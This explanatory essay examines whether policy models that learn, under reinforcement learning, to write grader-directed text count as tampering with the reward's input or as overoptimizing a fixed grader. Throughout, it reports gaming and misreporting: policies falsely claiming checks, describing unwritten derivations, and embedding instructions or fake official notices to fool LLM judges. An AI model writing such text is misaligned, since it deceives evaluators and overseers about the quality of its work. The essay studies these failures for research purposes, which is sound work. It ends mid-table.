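# When a Policy Manipulates Its Language-Model Grader: Reward-Input Tampering or Overoptimization?

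## How a language-model grader turns text into reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and an update makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers apply this method to language models that have already learned to predict and imitate text. The model being trained is called the policy, and its actions are the responses it writes. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing a final number with an answer key or running submitted code against tests. No such program exists for medical advice or explanations of scientific ideas, so developers often use another language model, called the grader, to score those responses.

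Some policies trained this way learn to produce grader-directed text, which raises the score substantially without helping with the task. Examples include praise for the response itself, a report of a check that never took place, and a request for a high score. How this text arises and what kind of failure it is depend on the details of the training loop.

### The training loop

Each step of training starts with a batch of prompts. The policy, a language model, writes several responses to each prompt. The responses differ because the policy draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Software then inserts each prompt and response into the grader prompt, a template with grading instructions, and sends the full text to the grader. It converts the grader's output into a number, and a learning algorithm uses these numbers to adjust the policy's weights.

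Training produces so many responses that nobody reads more than a sample of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy with a language-model judge as its only source of reward. They used 32 prompts a step and eight responses to each for 300 steps, so the judge graded 76,800 responses in one modest run. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used 512 responses a step for 10,400 steps, though it scored them with rules instead of a grader.

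Many of these runs use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores a response against the other responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to produce that response again, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a grader accepts one response in a group of eight, with reward 1, and rejects the other seven, with reward 0. The accepted response gets an advantage of about 2.5, and each rejected one gets about −0.35. If the grader had accepted six, each accepted response would have an advantage of only 0.54. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

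When the grader scores only the finished response, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in it. It therefore reinforces a sentence of self-praise in an accepted response as much as the working around it. GRPO does not check whether either is true. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the scoring procedure accepts, including mistakes. Many developers add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which slows this process but does not change its direction.

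### Reward models, judges and verifiers

Three kinds of model do the grading. A *reward model* is a network that outputs a single number for a response. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Usually, the difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability that the first response is preferred, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded preferences. DeepSeek-AI collected 66,000 such pairs for its helpfulness reward model. An earlier model compared each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and DeepSeek-AI kept only pairs with a clear margin. It did not use reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It also limited the preference-based reward to the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last stage of general training.

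An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to score a response or choose between two. The prompt often includes a rubric, which is a list of criteria worth points. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave their judge the conversation and the numbered criteria, and asked for only true or false on each. The reward is the total points earned divided by the total positive points available. One of their science questions is about how the pH of water depends on temperature. Three of its criteria carry 10, 9 and 4 points. If these were the whole rubric, a response that met only the first two would score 19/23, or about 0.83.

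To meet those criteria, a response only has to *state* that the pH of pure water changes and *mention* that the splitting of water molecules absorbs heat. A derivation is different, because a response can say it contains one when it doesn't.

A *model-based verifier* receives a reference answer in addition to the question and the response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the reward is 1 if the verifier decides that they agree and 0 if it decides that they don't. Developers use such verifiers where a string comparison would be too rigid, for example because it would treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

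Graders of the same kind can differ widely in quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on science questions. GPT-5 gave credit that the panel refused on 4.1% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 19.8%, and the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 31.0%. More accurate judges tend to cost more to run, and a training run needs many verdicts, so weak judges remain common.

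### The response as work and as evidence

When a program grades code by running tests, a comment claiming that the code works has no effect on the result. A language-model grader usually runs nothing. It infers the quality of a response from the prompt, the response itself, and perhaps a rubric or reference answer. The policy writes the response, which is both the work being graded and the grader's main evidence of its quality.

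When the grader has no reference answer, its scores can rise without any gain in accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a policy on grade-school mathematics with a copy of the same model as its judge. The judge saw only the question and the proposed answer. (The training method learned from pairs of accepted and rejected answers and was not GRPO, but the incentive is the same.) Zhou also compared the policy's answers with the known answers as a gold standard, a more trusted measure that plays no part in the reward. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. Zhou had deliberately suppressed the policy's written reasoning to keep accuracy low, and the gap was far smaller with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the size of the effect does not carry over to every setting. The wrong answers that fooled the judge also got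 shorter on average, and they were cleanly structured, plausible mistakes that contained no plea to the grader.

A grader can accept a response that contains no solution even when it has a reference answer to compare against. Zhao and colleagues found this in verifiers built on strong general models, which sometimes accepted a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase introducing a solution. They discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was producing openers of fewer than 30 tokens, which the verifier kept marking as correct.

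### Three kinds of grader-directed text

The text in these cases varies a good deal, and three kinds of it recur.

*Persuasive self-assessment* is a claim within a response that the response is good. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on a larger model's answers, then trained it by reinforcement learning against a rubric judge. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for claiming to be correct or to comply with the rubric. On a task that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy described a derivation instead of giving one, claimed to have written thousands of words, and received full marks. A differently trained policy wrote out formulas for the same task and scored 0.648. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote its evidence, the first policy's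 average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The habit may have begun before the reinforcement learning did. The larger model wrote its answers with the rubric in view and with orders to maximise the score, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some of those answers already contained claims of compliance, which the judge then rewarded. (The same orders told the larger model not to mention the rubric.)

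*False notes of verification* are reports of checks that did not happen. A model might write that substituting its algebra result back into the equation confirmed it, or that its code passed all the tests when nobody ran any. Unlike general praise, these notes describe an event, and they are harder to catch. If the substitution appears on the page, the grader can follow it, and it counts as work. If the response only mentions a check, the true and false reports can be identical. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines the wider problem of when reinforcement learning teaches a model to make claims it cannot support, using small open models on a synthetic task, a code task and grade-school mathematics.

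*Instructions addressed to the grader* are a way to seek a high score without arguing for the answer. A response might ask the grader for the top score, or include a passage made to look like an official notice from the people who run the grading system. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is grading as one stream and does not always keep them apart. Lyu and colleagues included imitation system messages among the 14 patterns they tested on judges. They deliberately planted those patterns in the policy's training data, so their runs do not show a policy inventing such passages on its own. To guard against this risk, Wang and colleagues told their second, independent judge to treat everything in the response as quoted material and not to follow any instructions in it.

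Some outputs raise a score undeservedly without fitting any of these headings. The empty openers that Zhao and colleagues saw assert nothing and ask for nothing. In another run by Wang and colleagues, the policy gradually began writing outlines that told the reader what to explain and discuss, and the judge gave full credit for explanations the policy never supplied. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, reports a run in which an agent filled its outputs with increasingly complex code-like strings until the judge began accepting wrong results. These cases share a mechanism with the three kinds above, but nobody could read them as a message to the grader, which will matter for what to call them.

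### "I checked this"

Suppose a policy answers questions, and half of its honest responses include the sentence "I checked this". Responses with the sentence are right 90% of the time, and those without it are right 60% of the time. The grader cannot work out the answers, but it is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often the responses are right. It gives 0.9 to a response with the sentence and 0.6 to one without. The mean score and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the grader has no bias over all the responses taken together.

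Suppose we now train the policy with GRPO. If four responses in a group of eight include the sentence "I checked this", those four get an advantage of about +0.94 and the other four get about −0.94. The advantage doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so training favors a wrong answer with the sentence over a right answer without it, and before long every response includes the sentence.

| | Responses with the sentence | Accuracy of those responses | Overall accuracy | Mean score |
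|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After training | 100% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Accuracy does not change because adding the sentence does not make an answer right. The sentence used to accompany correct answers, presumably because both were more common when the response was careful or the question was easy, and the policy has learned to produce the sentence without the care. If a share *s* of responses contains the sentence and the answers themselves do not change, the mean score is 0.6 + 0.3*s*, and the mean score minus the accuracy is 0.3*s* − 0.15. At *s* = 1, this difference is 0.15. Every response then scores 0.9, so every advantage is zero and training stops without correcting the error.

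The example assumes that the policy learns only to say the words. It could instead have learned to check its work, and accuracy might then have risen to 0.9 along with the score. The grader's scores would be the same either way, and saying the words is much easier to learn. A real grader would also have more than one sentence to evaluate and could catch some of the wrong answers, which would shrink the gap between score and accuracy.

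The 0.15 could be called either reward-input tampering or overoptimization. Nobody altered the grader or the code around it, but a sentence that used to carry information about the answer no longer does, because of the policy's own output. That is a reason to call it tampering with the input to the reward. It is equally true that the grader had learned a correlation and that training pushed the score past the point where the correlation held, which is the usual description of overoptimization. Or the name might depend on whether the policy writes the sentence out of a habit that happened to be rewarded, or because it represents a grader and acts on what it takes that grader to reward. The existing vocabulary does not settle this. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list overoptimization and reward tampering among the synonyms or near relations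 of reward hacking, but their own classification places manipulation of a judge and reward tampering on different levels.

Whether the behavior is called tampering or overoptimization matters in practice, because each name implies a different cause and so a different test and remedy. If the problem is tampering, researchers would examine what reaches the grader and try to give it evidence that the policy does not write. If it is overoptimization, they would examine the grader's errors, and improve the grader or train less against it. If the distinction depends on the policy's aims, the response and the score are not enough to settle it, and researchers have to find out what the policy represents about its grader.

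## The case that it is tampering with the reward's input

A reward function scores a record of the world, such as a camera image, a sensor reading or a piece of text. An agent that can change the record can raise its reward without doing the task. Reinforcement learning theorists described this problem years before developers began training language models against graders, and their definitions give the best grounds for calling text aimed at the grader a form of tampering.

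### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box", an imagined device that sits between an agent and the world. Each action consists of an ordinary act in the world and a small program *d* for the box to run. The world produces an observation *o*ᵉ, and the agent receives *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ). At the start, *d* passes everything through unchanged. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can write a program that replaces the reward with 1, the maximum.

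Ring and Orseau worked out when the agent would use the box. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than *P*. Leaving it alone is worth less than *Pr* + (1 − *P*), because the agent can get at most 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). This threshold is two-thirds when *r* is 0.5 and about 0.91 when *r* is 0.9, since an agent that is already doing well has less to gain.

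They compared four kinds of agent, and three of them use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent fakes its reward, an agent that tries to predict its inputs feeds itself predictable ones, and an agent with a fixed goal feeds itself observations that satisfy the goal. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has a reason to leave the box alone, because the box hides what it wants to learn. The goal-seeking agent is the closest to a policy with a language-model grader. Its success depends on observations alone, as a grader's score depends on text alone. (Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal agent, would find ways to control its reward channel, as LessWrong (2020), a forum on rationality and AI, records.)

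### Intended reward and observed reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general framework. They distinguish the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the *observed reward*, which the agent actually receives. The two can differ because the implemented reward function changes, or because an unchanged function works from inaccurate information. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

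They write the information that reaches the reward function as

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

Here S_t is the state of the world at time *t*, including the facts that matter for the task, and O_t is what the reward function receives as input. The parameter Θ^O_t describes the relation between the two. Some variation in this relation is harmless. For example, if the reward function uses the agent's camera, the image changes whenever the agent turns its head. An agent tampers with the input when it pushes Θ^O outside the range of variation that the designers intended.

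An action can then raise the reward along either of two causal paths:

- action → state → observation → reward
- action → Θ^O → observation → reward

Designers want the agent to raise its reward by changing the state. Everitt and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, to find the agent's *instrumental goals*, which are events it can cause that would raise its observed reward. A path through Θ^O shows that tampering may be such a goal, but not that tampering would raise the reward in any particular case. The diagram is conclusive only if there is no such path, because then tampering can't be an instrumental goal.

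Everitt and colleagues give the example of a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. A tile elsewhere on the grid adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent steps on it. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent walks. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The reward function still works as its designers built it, and the agent doesn't have to move the real diamond.

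This definition does not depend on what the agent wants or understands. Everitt and colleagues decline to say what sort of agent would find such a path, and remark that competence often comes before comprehension. GRPO does not require comprehension either, because it reinforces a high-scoring response whichever path raised the score.

### The same terms applied to a graded response

| Symbol | In the grid | In a graded response |
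|---|---|---|
| Action | A step in some direction | The tokens that the policy writes |
| State, S | Where the diamonds and rocks are | Whether the answer is right and whether the policy checked it |
| Relation, Θ^O | The pictures on the lens | How the wording depends on those facts |
| Observation, O | The camera image | The text that reaches the grader |
| Implemented reward function | The diamond counter | The grader's weights, its template, and the code that reads its verdict |
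| Observed reward, R | The count | The score |

The "I checked this" example fits the scheme closely. Before training, 60% of the right answers included the sentence (0.45 of 0.75), as did 20% of the wrong ones (0.05 of 0.25). These percentages describe Θ^O for this sentence. After training, both are 100%. Neither the state nor the grader has changed, so the entire 0.15 rise in the mean score came from the change in Θ^O.

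The percentages are only correlations, but Everitt and colleagues define the relation causally. Their definition, given "somewhat loosely" in a footnote, is based on how changing a task-relevant fact would affect the reward function's input. To apply it, a researcher would have to make the policy check some answers and skip others, then see whether the text changes.

Suppose the policy originally wrote the sentence because it had checked. Before training, making it skip the check would have removed the sentence, but after training it would make no difference. Training broke a causal link, so "tampering" is the right word. Now suppose the policy wrote the sentence when a question looked easy, and it usually got easy questions right. The 60% and 20% could be the same. But forcing it to check, or quietly correcting its answer, would not have changed the sentence even before training, so there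 was no causal link to break. The grader was relying on a correlation that later stopped holding. The score rises by 0.15 in both cases, so the scores alone can't distinguish them.

A policy has a stronger incentive to tamper than the agent with the camera in the grid. That agent sees through the same camera as the reward function, so when it covers the camera with pictures, it can no longer see the real diamonds. Everitt and colleagues point out that this drawback disappears when the agent and the reward function have separate views. A policy works from the question and its own reasoning, and it still has both after writing a false sentence in its response.

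### A picture in front of the camera

One objection to calling this tampering is that the grader receives exactly what the policy wrote, so the channel between them seems intact.

Everitt and colleagues answer this with the case of an agent that holds a picture in front of the camera. Most people would call this tampering, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. A definition that compared the image with the whole state of the world would miss the tampering, because the picture is part of the world too. The definition therefore refers only to the task-relevant facts, which here are the positions of the diamonds. A false note of verification works in the same way, since the grader receives an accurate copy of the sentence but inaccurate information about whether a check took place.

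The comparison with diamonds doesn't fit everything a grader assesses. A diamond exists apart from pictures of it, but some qualities, such as whether an explanation is clear or a poem rhymes, exist only in the text. The grader inspects those qualities directly, so a policy can change them only by changing the work. Tampering is possible only when the grade depends on a fact outside the text, such as whether the code ran, whether the policy looked something up, or whether a claim about the world is true.

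A worked solution to a mathematics problem falls in between. Its errors are on the page, but the grader has to do some mathematics to see them. A better mathematician would have caught the plausible wrong answers that got past Zhou's judge, so the term "tampering" fits them poorly. It is a much better fit for a report of a check that the grader cannot see.

### What range of text did the designers intend?

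In the grid, the designers clearly intend any fake diamond to be out of range. A developer who trains a policy against a grader seldom writes down which sentences a response may contain, and the rubric doesn't settle it either. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes natural-language criteria as inherently ambiguous and underspecified, and it covers policies that satisfy a criterion's literal wording while violating its meaning. It also treats this looseness as useful, because developers can adapt the criteria during training. Either way, someone has to decide from outside the rubric which sentences are allowed.

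There are at least three simple places to put it.

| | Any text the template accepts | Text without false statements | Text like the responses used to test the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim of checking | In range | In range | In range |
| False claim of checking | In range | Out of range | In range |
| Attractive formatting | In range | In range | In range, unless extreme |
| Plain instruction to the grader | In range | In range | Usually out of range |

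If every text is in range, no response can be tampering, and the definition is empty. A ban on false statements covers the false claim, the case most like the picture in front of the camera. It also covers an imitation of an official notice, which misrepresents who wrote it. But it misses a bare request for full marks, which contains no claim that could be false. A boundary based on familiarity puts the request out of range but leaves the false claim in range, because that claim can match a true one word for word. It also makes tampering hard to tell from overoptimization, since an unfamiliar response is just one on which nobody has shown the grader to be reliable.

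A better boundary follows from the causal footnote. The designers presumably expected claims about the work to depend on the work, so a policy leaves the intended range when it would write "I checked this" whether or not it had checked. Once training has put that sentence into every response, some of those responses will contain a real check. The sentence is true there, but it isn't evidence of the check, because the policy would have written it anyway. On this reading, tampering is a property of a policy, and a researcher can't establish it by finding one false sentence in one response.

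Formatting is different because nobody meant headings and bullet points to depend on whether an answer is right. A policy that adds them everywhere therefore breaks no intended dependence. Headings that readers like are part of the work. If the grader gives them more credit than readers would, the error is in the grader, and the policy has not tampered with its input.

Some researchers would not class even the false claim as tampering. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues sort exploits by where the weakness lies. They put formatting exploits under surface features, fabricated reasoning under shortcuts in how the policy reaches an answer, and manipulation of a judge, including by injected instructions, under the evaluator. They reserve "reward tampering" for a fourth class, in which an agent interferes with the tests, logs, tools and observation channels around it. This scheme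 is sensible for an agent with access to a computer, but it works less well for a grader that receives only the response, because the response is then the only observation channel.

### Does an injected instruction change the input or the function?

An instruction addressed to the grader fits the grid example badly because it need not hide anything, whereas the fake diamond covers an empty tile. The wrong answer may still be fully legible, and the grader marks it correct because of a sentence further down. The instruction changes how the grader treats the evidence, which looks more like interference with the reward function than with its input.

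Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, provide a way to make this precise. They write a language model as *g*(*s*, *d*), where *s* holds the instructions it should carry out and *d* holds the data it should only process. For a grader, *s* is the grading prompt and *d* the response. They then take an extra instruction *x* and compare two outputs:

*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*) and *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*)

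A model's separation score is the average difference between its outputs when *x* is part of the data and when *x* is part of the instructions. A model that joins the instructions and data into one text scores zero, because the joined text doesn't show which of the two *x* came from.

The designers of a grader think of their reward function as *g*(*s*, ·), the model with its grading prompt held fixed. If separation is zero, a response that contains *x* gets the score it would have got under a different function, *g*(*s* + *x*, ·). The policy has in effect added a line to the grading prompt. If it had opened the file and typed the line in, everybody would call that reward-function tampering. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game, and an agent could use it to set its own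 score. They list this case under reward-function tampering, even though the moves are ordinary input.

Real models confuse instructions with data. Zverev and colleagues built a set of 9,160 test items, each with a small instruction placed in the data. In one, the model should classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model answered the question instead of treating it as part of the passage. None of the models they tested scored high on separating instructions from data. Better prompts and fine-tuning either did little or made the models less useful. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the embedded instructions were harmless requests in everyday tasks, so we can't tell from these results how often a current grader would obey an instruction in a response. *ASIDE*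 (2025) is one attempt to build the separation into the model, by rotating the internal representation of every data token so that it differs from that of an instruction token. A grader with perfect separation would assess an instruction in a response without following it.

A good argument for the opposite answer uses a criterion from the tampering framework. Everitt and colleagues say that an implemented reward function "takes a concrete bitstring as input and is arbitrarily queryable", so a researcher can feed it any string and read off the reward. The relation between the world and that string can't be queried this way, because its input is a state of the world, which nobody can submit at will.

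A grader passes this test easily. Its weights, template and parsing code together turn any response into a number. Lyu and colleagues relied on this when they studied which loopholes a policy would find. They audited a judge with fixed strings and then used the same judge, in the same configuration, for training, so the false-positive rate they had measured for a string applied to exactly the reward that the policy later received. The judge received only the final boxed answer or, if there was none, the last 1,000 characters, so its observation function was unusually explicit. A string containing an instruction is one more possible input. Apart from any randomness in the judge's output, it gets the same score every time and doesn't affect the score of the next response. Code that runs inside a video game is different because it can alter the game for every later move.

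The disagreement is about what counts as the reward function. An injected instruction replaces the function for one response if the function is the grading prompt as the model applies it, but leaves it unchanged if the function is the whole procedure that turns a string into a number. The criterion of Everitt and colleagues favours the whole procedure, which is also what a developer can save, copy and test.

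Judges that compare two responses are a harder case. Both responses are in the same prompt, so an instruction in one can change how the judge treats the other. The judging procedure is still fixed if its input is the pair, but the standard applied to the honest response has changed because of text in the other response.

Showing that the function is unchanged does not prove that the input was tampered with. Input tampering is a good description of an imitation official notice, because the notice is false about who is speaking. But a plain request contains nothing false and leaves the evidence in view, so it may be simpler to say that the grader scores a certain kind of string too high. Everitt and colleagues do not count it as tampering when an agent merely seeks out states that the reward function overrates.

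### When the scores train the next reward model

A grader's false verdicts have wider effects when they are used to train a reward model. If an LLM judge labels the training pairs and prefers responses that claim to have been checked, the reward model learns to give points for the claim. Each false label then affects the score of every response the reward model grades, including those from other policies, whereas a false verdict used only as a reward affects one update of one policy.

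Everitt and colleagues count this as reward-function tampering. Designers rely on certain conditions to make the implemented reward function match the intended one, or come to match it. Usually these include that the agent does not alter the function's code or the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the function if it influences it by making such a condition fail. In another version of their grid, the rewards for rocks and diamonds can each be +1 or −1. The agent can flip either setting by stepping on a tile, and visiting the user restores the intended values. The agent gets the most observed reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything.

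Querying a fixed string now gives a clear result. A researcher can keep the old reward model and score one response, with and without a line of self-praise, under both the old and retrained models. If the line raises the score more under the retrained model, the reward function has changed. Because retraining always changes the function somehow, the researcher would also have to show that the extra credit came from labels the policy obtained through false claims.

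A policy can also distort its successor's reward without deceiving anyone. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst of each four became a training pair for a reward model. In 41.21% of the pairs only the preferred response contained the word, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its choices scored the response with the word higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses containing the word from 0.194 to 1.00.

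The labels in this experiment were correct, because the preferred responses were better. But a label records which response is better and not why, so the reward model learned to score responses partly on the word. Hahm and colleagues distinguish what happened here from reward tampering because the function changes to favour an unwanted behaviour, not to increase reward. They also note that this process doesn't require the policy to know that it is in training. Everitt and colleagues' definition has no condition about aims, so it arguably covers this case anyway.

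The altered reward model accounts for only part of the rise. Hahm and colleagues also used four outside reward models that had never seen the policy's data and did not favour the word. When these picked the best of up to 16 responses, they too selected more responses with the word, because the better ones contained it. To isolate the effect of the skewed preference data, Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on it for two ordinary models whose quality had no connection with the word. The word's frequency rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether a policy would develop such a link between quality and bias in normal training. If one did, more careful labelling would not help much. A labeller that verified every claim could exclude false reports of checking from the preference data, but in this experiment it would have chosen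 the same responses.

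## The case that it is overoptimization of a fixed grader

A grader's weights and prompt usually stay the same throughout a training run, so its scores come from a fixed function. Like any function learned from examples, it scores some texts higher than they deserve, and training pushes the policy toward those texts because it reinforces whatever scores well. On this view, grader-directed text is just one result of this process. The policy has not changed the function, and a false claim to have checked its work is as legitimate an input as a true one, because the developer built the grader to score whatever the policy writes.

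An exception in Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering supports this view. If a reward function (RF) wrongly assigns a high reward to certain states, an agent can collect it by visiting them "without influencing the relationship between task-features and RF-input". Suppose the diamond counter in their grid mistook one kind of rock for a diamond. An agent that pushed such a rock into the goal area would get the credit even though nothing was taped to the camera lens and the camera showed the rock accurately.

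The argument holds only if the grading function stays fixed, and sometimes it changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a paper on using a judge's confidence as a reward, reports that in DeepSeek-V4 the policy itself serves as the rubric-guided grader. Unless the developers score with a frozen copy, every update to such a policy also changes its grader.

### Proxy and gold reward

The standard way to measure overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labelled by this gold model. They then optimized a policy against the proxies and used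 the gold score only to measure the quality of the policy's responses.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* responses and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. For both, they measured how far the distribution of responses had moved from the initial policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Its unit here is the nat. For best-of-*n* it follows from *n* alone:

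KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *d* = √KL as the distance, and the gold reward of the initial policy set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

- best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α describes how much true quality the policy gains per unit of distance at first, and β describes how strongly that gain shrinks with distance. Both values depend on the optimization method and on the proxy's size and training data. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, the gold reward is *d* − 0.25*d*², which peaks at *d* = 2.

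| Responses sampled, *n* | KL (nats) | Distance, *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

By *d* = 4 the whole gain is gone, although the proxy score has kept rising. Reaching that point with best-of-*n* would take 24 million responses per prompt, which nobody samples in practice, but Gao and colleagues did sample 60,000. They had chosen the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, so the larger experiment tested its predictions, and they held.

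Reinforcement learning moves the policy a much greater distance for the same effect. Its formula peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), which would be about 20 with the same two coefficients. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

Two of their results support the fixed-grader view. Best-of-*n* sampling produces a gap between proxy and gold scores without training the policy, so such a gap can arise even if the policy hasn't learned to please graders. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same, whereas larger proxy models smoothly reduced overoptimization. The grader's quality mattered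 much more than the policy's size, at least over the two policy sizes they tried.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The reinforcement learning formula for overoptimization also works for direct alignment methods, which adjust a policy on preference pairs without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons as a stand-in for gold reward, and the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting the training objective for length, a feature that weaker models rely on, did not remove overoptimization.

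Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They modelled responses as having independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and proved that the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where K is the KL the policy may spend, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The first term in the brackets gives the √KL rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The second is a ceiling: *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and in this model they carry no information about any others. Once K passes roughly log(*pM*), further optimization has no more real information to exploit. The bound explains the rise and the ceiling but does not itself predict a fall.

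They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The best gold reward followed √log *M* closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%, so collecting more preferences postpones the trouble slowly. (They selected and reweighted sampled responses, and did not train a policy.)

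When the grader is an LLM judge, quality may not rise even at first. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used GRPO to train policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics against frozen judges that saw no reference answer. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 0.04. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The larger policy gained 0.054 when Wang rewarded correct answers instead, so the judge was the problem there. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, so it may not have been able to improve under this recipe at all.

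For this reason Wang does not call the result overoptimization in Gao's sense, where the proxy helps first and hurts later. The judges accepted many wrong answers before training began, and training made such answers more common. This is still close to what the fixed-grader argument predicts. Judges that better separated right from wrong answers at the start were fooled less by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 pairings. The wrong answers the judges accepted were ordinary ones. In one, every step is correct until the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31.

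A policy can overoptimize even a grader that does not understand language. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions with a fixed reward for surface features of legal writing, such as citations and Latin terms. The reward climbed steadily while accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Accuracy fell below the 0.5 expected from guessing because the policy had largely stopped answering the questions. A feature counter can't be persuaded or given orders, so "manipulation" adds little to the description of this run.

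### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, quotes his 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) separates four ways in which this happens, while noting that they often occur together. The "I checked this" example can illustrate all of them:

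| Kind | What breaks the link between score and quality | With "I checked this" |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score includes noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | A wrong answer happens to come with the sentence and wins |
| Extremal | Optimization goes beyond the range in which the link held | A response repeats the claim fifty times, unlike anything in the grader's training data |
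| Causal | The score relies on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it | The policy adds the sentence without checking |
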